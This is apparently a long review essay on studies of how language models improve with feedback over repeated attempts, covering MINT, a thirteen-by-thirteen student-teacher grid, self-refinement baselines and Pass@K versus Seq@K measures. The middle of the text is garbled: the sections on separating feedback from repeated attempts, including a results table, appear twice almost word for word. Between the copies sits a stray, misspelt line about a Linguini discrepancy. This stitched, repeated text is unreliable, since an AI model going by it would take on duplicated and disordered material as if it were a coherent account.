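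Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve problems could be independent of the ability to teach. Their most striking example is the instruct version of CodeLLaMA-34B, which had the lowest score of the seven but was the second-best teacher. But that score is misleading. The model solved only 2.2% of the code problems, mainly because it put its programs between the wrong markers and the software couldn't read them. It didn't need those markers to teach, so its advice may have drawn on programming skills that its score doesn't reflect.

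Seven teachers are also too few to establish that teaching ability is independent of solving ability. The rank correlation between the teachers' own scores and the student's gain is about 0.29, which, with so few models, is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The data show that a good solver can be a bad teacher, and that the large gain from GPT-4's feedback doesn't carry over to other teachers.

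### GPT-4 compared with human teachers

To compare GPT-4's comments with human ones, the team selected 113 transcripts in which the student had not succeeded on its first turn and cut each off at a random turn. Two people each wrote the next comment for about half of the transcripts. Two others then compared these comments with GPT-4's at the same points.

They judged GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human comment more helpful in 8.8%, and the two equally helpful in 36.3%. They also said GPT-4's comment seemed more human in 22.1% of cases and the human-written comment did in 8.0%, with the rest tied.

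GPT-3.5, the student, solved 32.7% of the problems when it continued from the human comments and 33.6% when it continued from GPT-4's, a difference of one problem across 113 transcripts. It did about as well with either, even though the judges strongly preferred GPT-4's comments. Wang and colleagues don't report how GPT-3.5 did from the same points without any comment, so we can't tell how much either kind helped.

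The human writers took an average of 96 seconds per comment. At the average American hourly wage of $33.82, 100 comments would cost about $90. A complete run of MINT with GPT-4's comments cost about $100, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 7% of the cost of using human teachers. This saving is much of the appeal of simulated users. But the human comparison used two people who commented on problems in many fields, with no indication that they were experts in any of them. Experts with more time might have written better comments. Wang and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may not reproduce the full variety of human responses, particularly on questions of values such as policy-making.

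### Instruction tuning and RLHF

Developers usually train a base model further before they release it as an assistant. In supervised instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train it to produce responses that people prefer. Wang and colleagues expected such training to help models in long interactions and were surprised to find that it usually made them perform worse.

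The largest drop was in CodeLLaMA-34B, where instruction tuning lowered the score by 11.1 points with the lazy user and by 15.4 with GPT-4's comments. RLHF lowered LLaMA-2-70B's scores by 8.5 and 8.7 points, respectively. The gain from comments often shrank as well, from 13.5 to 7.8 points for CodeLLaMA-13B and from 4.9 to 1.7 for LLaMA-2-7B. For LLaMA-2-70B, it hardly changed, going from 8.9 to 8.7.

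Results differ greatly between types of task, which the overall scores don't show. The table shows success rates with the lazy user before and after the additional training.

| Model | Training | Reasoning | Household | Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | RLHF | 2.9 → 13.6 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 9.7 → 7.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | RLHF | 3.5 → 19.6 | 50.0 → 3.7 | 5.2 → 2.2 | 14.5 → 11.9 |
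| LLaMA-2-70B | RLHF | 18.7 → 20.2 | 59.0 → 21.6 | 12.5 → 8.8 | 26.4 → 17.9 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | instruction tuning | 17.4 → 14.9 | 63.4 → 37.3 | 18.4 → 2.2 | 28.2 → 17.1 |
| Lemur-70B | instruction tuning | 16.1 → 31.6 | 61.2 → 59.7 | 15.4 → 27.2 | 26.3 → 37.0 |

All three LLaMA-2 models became better at reasoning after RLHF but much worse at household tasks. The finding that RLHF hurts in long interactions therefore comes almost entirely from ALFWorld, where the student has to control a simulation through Python functions. Wang and colleagues write that it is hard to conclude that RLHF hurts in general, and on their project page they suggest that the problem may be applying RLHF mainly to single-turn data.

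CodeLLaMA-7B and Lemur-70B were exceptions to the general pattern and improved with instruction tuning. Vicuna-7B also did better than its base model, LLaMA-2-7B. Wang and colleagues speculate that Vicuna and Lemur benefited from training on real multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT. Tuning raised Lemur's scores but not its gain from comments, which fell from 7.5 points to 6.7.

Formatting errors account for some of the loss. The instruct version of CodeLLaMA-34B put its code between the wrong markers in every code problem, probably because its developers had used those markers in its training data. The code problems make up about a third of its total loss. Vicuna often placed a backslash before an underscore, which is a syntax error in Python. The 13B version did this in 87% of household tasks and 90% of code problems. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in about 15% of the ChatGPT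 conversations used to train Vicuna.

Comments did not easily fix either problem. In one printed run, GPT-4 repeatedly told Vicuna that the backslashes didn't belong there. Vicuna apologised, said it would remove them and wrote them again. In another, CodeLLaMA switched to the right markers only after GPT-4 had made the same comment twice. It left the program between the markers unchanged, although both comments had also pointed out that the program checked whether brackets were balanced and not whether they were nested.

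Whenever MINT's software can't parse a response, it returns an explanation of the required markers, with or without a teacher. Students in the lazy-user condition therefore also have a chance to correct their formatting, which limits how much a teacher's formatting corrections add to the feedback gain.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, supports the idea that the choice of training data matters. The team collected about 7,000 multi-turn interactions, favouring those in which a model corrected its own mistakes, and mixed them with ordinary conversations to train LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, another small open model. The trained models improved on agent tasks without losing their general abilities. But the new interactions were with software and simulated environments, so the experiment provides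 little evidence about learning from a teacher's comments.

### Problems that GPT-3.5 found hard

Wang and colleagues selected MINT's 586 problems from 29,307, partly based on how GPT-3.5 performed. They first removed multiple-choice questions with fewer than four options, which a student could guess too easily, and whole subjects in MATH and MMLU where GPT-3.5 needed few turns. They then ran GPT-3.5 on the rest without comments and discarded the problems it finished quickly. The paper and their 2024 poster give the cutoff as two turns, but the paper's appendix gives it as fewer than two. Finally, they drew a smaller sample with the same proportion of problems that GPT-3.5 had solved. They kept all 134 household tasks.

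This selection makes GPT-3.5 look worse on its first turn than it would on the original test sets. Its low starting score of 2.7% also makes its improvement per turn look larger. The comparison between Claude 2 and Claude Instant is more reliable, because neither model was used in the selection.

Removing easy problems also makes the gain from feedback larger than it would be on ordinary problems. Suppose a student solves 500 of 1,000 problems immediately, and comments help it solve 75 of the others that it would otherwise have failed. The gain is 7.5 points on the full set, but 15 points once the 500 easy problems are removed. It is reasonable to test feedback where students need it, but a 15-point gain on MINT is not an estimate of how much comments would help in everyday use.

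The teacher's strength is harder to correct for. GPT-4 can solve 69.5% of the problems on its own, so it can often produce the answer even when the researchers don't provide it. Its comment on the cubic equation, which includes the correct expression, shows how it can pass on its own solution while appearing to teach a method. The benchmark gives a student model the same credit for copying such an expression as for correcting its reasoning.

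GPT-4's comments evidently didn't include all the information it had. GPT-3.5 reached only 51.4% with those comments. Even when GPT-4 was given the correct solutions, GPT-3.5 solved just 53% of the reasoning problems and 48% of the code problems, far fewer than if it could have copied every answer. But these totals don't show how many of the extra successes came from copying. To find out, researchers could check the comments for answers, or give the model a similar new problem after the feedback and see whether it avoids the same mistake. MINT does neither, and each run covers only one problem.

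### Later runs without the comments

Other researchers have used parts of MINT, mostly to test models without a teacher. *AIOS* (2024), which describes software for running many agents at once, uses only the code problems, with a limit of five turns. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) reports success rates by task type for its own model and several others. The project page now also lists separate subsets for mathematics and code.

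No one seems to have reported feedback gains on MINT for models released in 2025 or 2026. Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer (2026) report the most recent MINT results in *CollabSciReM*, for which they trained small open models from 2024 to hold better conversations about research. They give success rates within five turns but mention no condition with a teacher's comments. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 66.1% to 69.6% with this training, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 47.1% to 36.9%.

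The Qwen scores are close to GPT-4's 69.5% from 2023, but the two were probably measured on different sets of problems. Gaddipati and colleagues describe MINT as a set of mathematical problems, and nearly all their scores correspond to whole numbers of successes over three runs of 225 problems, the number in MINT's mathematics subset. GPT-4 scored 67.4% on the reasoning problems as a whole.

Repeating the feedback condition with today's leading models would require replacing GPT-4 as the teacher. GPT-4 gained nothing from its own comments, and these models are far stronger than it was in 2023, so they would probably learn little from it. Results with a stronger teacher would not be comparable with the originals. The problems would also need replacing, because they come from test sets that were public before these models were trained, and they were hard for GPT-3.5, a much weaker model.

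## Separating feedback from repeated attempts

MINT compared students with and without comments, but it allowed only two proposed solutions per problem, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. Cupiał and colleagues give their students ten attempts. Their students are thirteen open-weight models from 2024 to 2026: four of Google's Gemma 4 models, four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three small Llama 3 models from Meta and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. All are much less capable than today's leading models, but some have a dedicated reasoning mode, which no MINT student had.

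### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Each model works as a student with every model as its teacher, including itself, which makes 169 pairs. Every pair works on four sets of tasks:

- Omni-MATH, olympiad-level mathematics (512 episodes);
- Codeforces, programming problems in which the student's program has to pass up to 16 tests (512 episodes);
- BBEH Linguini, puzzles that require the student to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language (300 episodes);
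- ARC-AGI-1, puzzles in which the student infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid (400 episodes).

After each attempt, a program checks the answer, and the episode ends if it is correct. Otherwise, the teacher reads the task and the attempt and writes feedback, and the student tries again. The teacher is instructed to find the most important mistake and provide the most useful piece of information without revealing the final answer. The student sees only the task, its latest attempt and the feedback on that attempt. The loop comes from Klissarov and colleagues, whose teacher also saw the correct solution. The teachers in the main experiment here don't see it, because small models tend to reveal it.

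The repeated-attempt baseline is self-refinement, which has no teacher. After a wrong answer, the student receives a fixed instruction to correct its solution. In the self-feedback condition, the student model also writes the feedback.

A teacher can convey a great deal without revealing the final answer. In one printed ARC episode, Gemma4-31B had to build a cross from four copies of a coloured shape. It recognised the cross but mirrored the right and bottom arms instead of rotating them. GPT-OSS-120B, as the teacher, told it how far to rotate the shape for each arm. The student followed these directions and succeeded on its second attempt. The directions contained the whole rule, though not the grid, and finding the rule is the main difficulty of an ARC puzzle.

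### Raw gain and normalised gain

If acc@K is the share of problems that a student solves within K attempts, then

raw gain = acc@10 − acc@1

normalised gain = (acc@10 − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1)

With Gemma4-26B as its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11.0% of the Omni-MATH problems on the first attempt and 51.8% within ten. Its raw gain is 40.8 points. Its normalised gain, the share of initially failed problems that it eventually solved, is 0.408 / 0.890, or 46%. Normalised gain makes it easier to compare students with different starting scores, since a student that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

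Neither measure subtracts the effect of retrying. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 9.4% to 24.6% through self-refinement, without a teacher. It reached 51.8% with teacher feedback, so its gain from feedback is 51.8 − 24.6 = 27.2 points, much less than the raw gain.

Most of the raw gain comes early, but retrying without feedback can produce the same pattern. The second attempt, the first to follow feedback, accounts for 30.5% to 58.1% of the gain, depending on the task set, and the first five attempts account for 70.8% to 86.8%. A student with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each independent attempt would solve 51% of problems within two attempts, 83% within five and 97% within ten. The second attempt would then account for 31% of the student's total gain, and the first five for 79%.

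### What remains after subtracting self-refinement

The table gives accuracy after ten attempts, averaged over the thirteen students, with the raw gain in brackets. "Best teacher" means the teacher that led to each student's highest score. The last column is the share of the best-teacher gain that remains after subtracting the self-refinement gain. For Omni-MATH this is (36.9 − 20.7) / 36.9, or 44%.

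| Task set | Self-refinement | Self-feedback | Best teacher | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) | 44% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 49% |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 57% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) | 50% |

About half of the improvement with the best teacher would have happened without a teacher. For self-feedback, only 16% to 32% of the gain remains after subtracting the improvement from repeated attempts alone.

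Cupiął's text and table disagree slightly about Linguini.

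## Separating feedback from repeated attempts

MINT compared students with and without comments, but it allowed only two proposed solutions per problem, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison with newer models. Cupiał and colleagues give their students ten attempts. The students are thirteen open-weight models from 2024 to 2026: four Gemma 4 models from Google, four Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba, three small Llama 3 models from Meta and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. All are well behind today's leading models, but some have a dedicated reasoning mode, which no MINT student had.

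### Thirteen students and thirteen teachers

Each model works as a student with every model as its teacher, including itself, which makes 169 pairs. Every pair works on four sets of tasks:

- Omni-MATH, olympiad-level mathematics (512 episodes);
- Codeforces, programming problems in which the student's program has to pass up to 16 tests (512 episodes);
- BBEH Linguini, puzzles that require the student to work out the rules of an unfamiliar language (300 episodes);
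- ARC-AGI-1, puzzles in which the student infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid (400 episodes).

After each attempt, a program checks the answer, and the episode ends if it is correct. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the task and the attempt and writes feedback, and the student tries again. The teacher is instructed to find the most important mistake and provide the most useful piece of information without revealing the final answer. The student sees only the task, its latest attempt, and the feedback on that attempt. The loop comes from Klissarov and colleagues, whose teacher also saw the correct solution. The teachers in the main experiment here don't see it, because small models tend to reveal such solutions.

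The repeated-attempt baseline is self-refinement, which has no teacher. After a wrong answer, the student receives a fixed instruction to correct its solution. In the self-feedback condition, the student's own model also writes the feedback.

A teacher can reveal how to solve a task without revealing the final answer. In one printed ARC episode, Gemma4-31B had to build a cross from four copies of a coloured shape. It recognised the cross but mirrored the right and bottom arms instead of rotating them. Feedback from the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, specified how far to rotate the shape for each arm. The student followed these directions and succeeded on its second attempt. The feedback gave the student the whole rule, though not the finished grid, and finding the rule is the main difficulty of an ARC puzzle.

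### Raw gain and normalised gain

If acc@K is the share of problems that a student solves within K attempts, then

raw gain = acc@10 − acc@1

normalised gain = (acc@10 − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1)

With Gemma4-26B as its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11.0% of the Omni-MATH problems on the first attempt and 51.8% within ten attempts. Its raw gain is 40.8 points. Its normalised gain, the share of initially failed problems that it eventually solved, is 0.408 / 0.890, or 46%. Normalised gain makes it easier to compare students with different starting scores, since a student that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 points.

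Neither measure subtracts the effect of retrying. In its self-refinement run, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 9.4% to 24.6% without a teacher. It reached 51.8% with teacher feedback, so its feedback gain is 51.8 − 24.6 = 27.2 points, much less than the raw gain.

The second attempt, the first to follow feedback, accounts for 30.5% to 58.1% of the raw gain, depending on the task set, and the first five attempts account for 70.8% to 86.8%. But retrying without feedback can produce the same pattern. A student with an independent 30% chance of solving any problem on each attempt would reach 51% after two attempts, 83% after five and 97% after ten. The second attempt would account for 31% of the total gain over ten attempts, and the first five would account for 79%.

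### What remains after subtracting self-refinement

The table gives accuracy after ten attempts, averaged over the students, with the raw gain in brackets. "Best teacher" means the teacher each student scored highest with. The last column is the share of the best-teacher gain that remains after subtracting the self-refinement gain. For Omni-MATH this is (36.9 − 20.7) / 36.9, or 44%.

| Task set | Self-refinement | Self-feedback | Best teacher | Share remaining |
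|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) | 44% |
| Codeforces | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 49% |
| BBEH Linguini | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 57% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) | 50% |

About half of the improvement with the best teacher would have happened without one. For self-feedback, only 16% to 32% of the improvement remains after subtracting the improvement from repeated attempts alone.

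Cupiał and colleagues write that self-feedback lowered final accuracy on Linguini by 1.2 points, but their table shows a 0.6-point increase. The thirteen students' individual scores, which they also report, average to the figures in the table. Either way, the difference is close to zero.

These averages hide large differences between students. On Omni-MATH, self-feedback beat self-refinement for six students (all four Qwen models and the two larger Gemmas), did worse for six and tied for one. Here are five of the thirteen:

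| Student on Omni-MATH | First attempt | Self-refinement | Self-feedback | Best teacher | Feedback gain, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 51.8% | +27.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8% | 34.4% | 62.9% | 68.0% | +33.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | 42.4% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 72.9% | +6.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 65.1% | 60.5% | 70.1% | +5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.5% | 67.8% | 61.5% | 69.7% | +1.9 |

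GPT-OSS-120B scored 6.3 points lower with its own feedback than with plain retries, and even feedback from its best teacher barely raised its score. Qwen3.5-9B gained 28.5 points from its own feedback, although it had no more information as the teacher than as the student.

A limit on the length of answers may explain part of this. Gemma4-26B solved only about 24% of the Omni-MATH problems on its first attempt, while the smaller Gemma4-E4B solved 45%. On Codeforces, the figures were 34% and 56%. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at both subjects. Each answer could have at most 8,192 tokens, and a model that reasons at length may run out before it reaches a conclusion. Self-feedback would give such a model another 8,192 tokens to think about the problem before it writes a short comment. Cupiał and colleagues don't report how many answers hit the limit, but they warn that a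 very large jump on the second attempt can come from formatting or the set-up of the first turn.

*RefineBench* (2025), which contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, supports the overall pattern. Most models improved little over five turns of self-refinement but improved substantially when given feedback.

### Choosing the best of thirteen

The best-teacher scores overestimate what a teacher adds, because Cupiał and colleagues chose each student's teacher after seeing the results. The student itself was among the candidates, so the best teacher could never do worse than self-feedback. Even if all thirteen teachers were equally good, chance alone would put the highest score up to about 4 points above the average with this many episodes.

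Averaging over all the teachers avoids this problem. The paper also gives the average gap between each student's best and worst teacher, so readers can estimate how the worst teachers did. The table shows the feedback gain over self-refinement in points.

| Task set | Best teacher | Average teacher | Worst teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | +16.6 | +8.2 | +0.8 |
| Codeforces | +15.9 | +7.6 | −0.4 |
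| BBEH Linguini | +9.6 | +2.4 | −2.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | +15.0 | +9.6 | +6.0 |

With an average teacher, the feedback gain was about half as large on Omni-MATH and Codeforces and a quarter as large on Linguini. The worst teachers were about as useful as no teacher, except on ARC.

Luck can't explain all of the best teachers' advantage, though. Gemma4-26B was the best teacher for 10 of the 13 students on Omni-MATH and 8 on Codeforces, so picking it in advance would have given much of the benefit on both. On Linguini, it was the best teacher for only three.

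Another problem with the ARC figures is that Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt in its self-refinement run, compared with about 53% in its feedback runs. The first attempt comes before any feedback, so these scores should be nearly the same. The gap is far too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the runs. Without Gemma4-31B as a student, the best teacher's gain falls from 15.0 to about 12 points, and the gain from self-feedback falls from 8.7 to about 5.

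### The verdict is also feedback

Students in the self-refinement condition get some feedback. The instruction to revise appears only after a wrong answer, so they can infer that the answer was wrong. The episode also ends as soon as they answer correctly, which prevents them from changing a correct answer. The baseline therefore includes the benefit of knowing whether an answer is correct, and the feedback gain measures what the teacher's words add.

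That benefit can be large. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 reviewed and revised its answers up to twice. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the researchers stopped it once it was right, but fell to 74.7% when it had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the researchers stopped it and fell to 41.8% when it decided for itself.

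Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested how much it helps GPT-4 to have its errors explained, beyond being told whether its answer is correct. GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts at each of 100 problems per task, and a reliable program checked every answer. In one condition, GPT-4 received only the original question each time, without its earlier answers or any feedback.

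| Task | One attempt | Verdict only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (reach 24 by arithmetic) | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks) | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

They conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference. This is true of three tasks, but in Blocksworld, pointing out the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, about 4.5 standard errors. Mystery Blocksworld, one of the three, is the same task with the names obscured, so the feedback might be that the action "succumb" requires "pain" to be true. GPT-4 evidently couldn't use this kind of explanation, though it could use one about blocks.

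On Codeforces and ARC, the teachers in Cupiał and colleagues' experiment also get information that the retrying student apparently lacks. The Codeforces teacher sees how many tests the program passed and details of the first failure. The ARC teacher may see that the student's grid has the wrong shape or how it differs from the hidden answer. So even self-feedback includes outside information on these tasks. In FeedbackEval, feedback that included the failed tests scored 4.8 points higher than a bare verdict, about as much as self-feedback added on Codeforces (4.2). A stricter baseline would give the test reports directly to the retrying student.

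### Fresh attempts may be a stronger baseline

Self-refinement shows the student its last wrong answer, which can make another wrong answer more likely. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared revisions with the same number of independent attempts. Models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families did better with independent attempts on competition mathematics and programming. The gap remained or grew when a perfect checker picked the best answer from each set.

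Longer prompts didn't seem to be the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy almost unchanged, at 61% to 63%. But models thought for less time and gave more similar answers when they could see an earlier solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro once submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth solutions while it kept failing the same test.

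Other experiments found similar repetition:

- Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model by reinforcement learning on single answers. On problems it failed five times in a row, it gave the identical answer every time in about 70% of cases.
- In Gumaan's experiments, small models that always chose the likeliest next token repeated a failed command exactly in 19% of cases. They had never produced that command before seeing it fail.
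- Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, estimate that 54% of runs got stuck on a narrow set of answers within four rounds. One of their models was GPT-OSS-120B, which got stuck in 57% of runs on olympiad questions when it critiqued and revised its own work.

Rance and colleagues switched between two models during a run, which reduced the share of stuck runs by 21 percentage points. An outside teacher may help in the same way, since its comments bring in another model's ideas even if they misdiagnose the mistake. To check this, researchers could give the student a strong teacher's comment on a different attempt. If the student still improved, the diagnosis couldn't be the reason.

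Unlike Yen and colleagues, Cupiał and colleagues don't compare their teachers with ten fresh attempts. If fresh attempts would also beat self-refinement in Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the gains from feedback in the tables are too high.

Some older results suggest that good outside feedback would still help more than repeated attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared generating and repairing programs with generating the same total number of fresh ones. With GPT-4, ten fresh programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. Two fresh programs with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. But when a stronger model explained the errors to a weaker one, repairs beat fresh attempts at every budget tested. Replacing GPT-4's own explanations with a human programmer's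 raised its repair success rate from 33.3% to 52.6%.

### Strong students and good teachers

To compare the influence of the student and the teacher, Cupiał and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in raw gain across the 169 pairs each one's identity predicts on its own. Depending on the task set, the student accounts for 80% to 96% of the variation and the teacher for 1% to 13%. They conclude in their ICML abstract that the main limit is the student's ability to turn a diagnosis into a correct next attempt.

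The calculation doesn't fully support this conclusion, because raw gain includes the benefit of retrying. In self-refinement on Omni-MATH, which involves no teacher, Llama-3.2-1B gained 7.4 points and Qwen3.5-27B gained 49.6. Such differences count towards the student's share. When each student has its best teacher, subtracting the self-refinement gain removes more than half of the variance between students on Omni-MATH. Students may still matter more than teachers after this correction, but probably by a smaller margin. The choice of teacher also matters for a given student, with an average gap of 9 to 16 points between the best and worst teachers.

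A similar problem affects the finding that first-attempt accuracy doesn't predict how well a student uses feedback. On Codeforces, averaged over all teachers, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 68.3% to 81.2%, while Gemma4-31B rose from 57.5% to 91.1%. Their normalised gains are 41% and 79%. But with self-refinement alone the gains are already 29% and 63%, so most of Gemma's advantage comes from recovering better without a teacher. Compared with self-refinement, an average teacher added 3.7 percentage points of accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B and 6.9 for Gemma4-31B. The ranking on the first attempt is still a poor guide to the ranking after ten attempts.

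First-attempt accuracy doesn't reliably identify good teachers either. For a given student, the rank correlation between a teacher's own first-attempt score and the student's results averages 0.21 on Omni-MATH and 0.53 on Codeforces, with the other two benchmarks in between. In 30% to 41% of comparisons between two teachers, the one with the lower score was the better teacher. MINT found a similar mismatch with only seven teachers. However, Gemma4-26B was often the best teacher despite suspiciously low first-attempt scores. If the length limit held those scores down, part of the mismatch arises because they understate the model's skill.

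### Longer histories and teachers that know the answer

In further tests with the four Gemma models, Cupiał and colleagues let both student and teacher see up to five previous turns. They measured the average of acc@1 to acc@10, which is higher when the student succeeds earlier. Going from one turn to five raised this average by 9.4 points on Omni-MATH and 12.3 on Codeforces. On Codeforces, the increase was about 21 points when the teacher had a higher first-attempt score than the student, and about 5 for the other pairs. A strong teacher might recognise a repeated mistake, but the student saw the longer history too, so the test can't separate the effect of the teacher's longer history from that of the student's. It also lacks a self-refinement run for each history length.

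A longer history can have drawbacks even when it fits in the model's context window. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports experiments in which seeing the full conversation helped models keep what was already right but made them less likely to reason beyond the feedback.

Cupiał and colleagues then gave the teachers the correct answer. With a five-turn history, this raised accuracy after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3% on Linguini, but only from 36.2% to 40.8% on ARC. On Omni-MATH, average accuracy over the ten attempts rose from 42.8% to 47.5% with the answer and to 47.1% with the full solution. On Codeforces, where teachers already saw test results, a reference solution raised this average from 54.7% to 55.6%. Linguini is the hardest of the four sets for these models, so its teachers probably had the most to gain from seeing the answer.

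Some teachers may also have given away the answer. A language model that checked feedback on Omni-MATH and Linguini classified no more than 5% of any teacher's comments as revealing information that made the problem trivial. But if each comment had an independent 5% chance of a leak, a student that failed nine times and read nine comments would see at least one leak 37% of the time. Students fail often on Linguini, so even a low leak rate per comment could account for a sizeable part of the increase there.

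## How models revise short answers and long reports

The grid of students and teachers shows how many problems each student ends up solving, but not what the student changes between attempts. Two evaluations from 2026 examine those changes. Yen and colleagues follow short answers and programs, mostly through five attempts. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows research reports, often thousands of words long, through two rounds of feedback.

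### Pass@K and Seq@K

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@K is the share that it solves at least once in K independent attempts from the same prompt. Seq@K is the share that it solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure and can see its earlier attempts. Seq@K is much the same as Cupiał and colleagues' acc@K, but Yen and colleagues add that a Seq@K score is well defined only if the kind of feedback is specified.

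Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any problem in one attempt. Its Pass@4 is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If its Seq@4 were 90%, the feedback would evidently have helped. If its Seq@4 were 60%, the model's earlier answers might have lowered its score, for example because it kept repeating them.

This reading assumes that all the problems are equally hard. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give the general formula

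Pass@K = 1 − E[(1 − p)^K]

where p is the chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt and E is the average over problems. Suppose the model has a 60% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its Pass@1 is still 30%, but its Pass@4 is only ½ × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%. A Seq@4 of 60% would now suggest that the feedback helped. Each failure also makes it likelier that the problem is one of the impossible ones. After one failure, the chance that another independent attempt succeeds drops from 30% to 17%, and after three it is about 4%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a pile-up of very hard problems can make the overall success rate climb far more slowly than the rate on any single problem.

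For a given Pass@1, differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower Pass@K. A sequential score clearly above 76% is therefore informative whether or not the tasks are equally hard, but a lower score is ambiguous until someone measures Pass@4 directly. This effect can be large. On one of Yen and colleagues' task sets, Claude Opus 4.7 had a Pass@1 of 43%, which would imply a Pass@5 of 94% if all the tasks were equally hard, but the measured Pass@5 was 63%.

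### How feedback changes the rankings

Yen and colleagues tested 16 models, including Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The tasks come from seven sets:

- AdvancedIF, which tests complex instructions;
- two parts of CLBench, on domain knowledge (DKR) and on applying systems of rules (RSA);
- HealthBench, on medical questions;
- ResearchRubrics, on research questions;
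- MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, in which the model writes a Python function and then a harder one that builds on it.

Tests check the code. For the other task sets, a model grades each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In most of these sets, an answer fails if it misses any criterion. Most comparisons outside coding use about 30 tasks, so each task is worth about 3 percentage points.

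On AdvancedIF, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest Pass@5 of seven models, at 50.0%, but tied for the highest Seq@5, at 100%. Its lead was small, because all seven models scored at least 93.3% with feedback. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 33.3 points to 6.7 points, or two tasks. The feedback listed the grader's verdict on every criterion, and nearly all the models could eventually fix a listed fault.

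On HumanEval Pro, feedback had the opposite effect and spread the models out:

| Student on HumanEval Pro | Pass@5 | Seq@5, verdict only | Seq@5, details of failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |

By Pass@5, Gemini was the worst of the four. With details of the failed tests, it solved almost twice as many problems as Qwen.

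The middle column is a repeated-attempt baseline, since those students learned only that their code had failed. Adding test details raised scores above that baseline by 36 points for Sonnet, 56 for Gemini, 20 for DeepSeek and 13 for Qwen. The verdict alone raised Sonnet's score by 26 points over independent attempts, and by 17 on MBPP Pro. Yen and colleagues think that Sonnet could work out why its code had failed. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the verdict changed the score by at most 3.3 points on either set. None of the four did appreciably worse with a verdict and its old answers than with fresh attempts, whereas the models in Gu and colleagues' experiments did.

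Some of the gain from test details may come from clarifying an unclear task. The feedback includes up to two failed tests with the expected output. Yen and colleagues excluded 15 of their 100 coding problems because the tests call a function that the prompt never names, and they warn that other defects may remain. A student that learns from a test what the problem required has used the feedback, but it hasn't necessarily corrected its own mistake.

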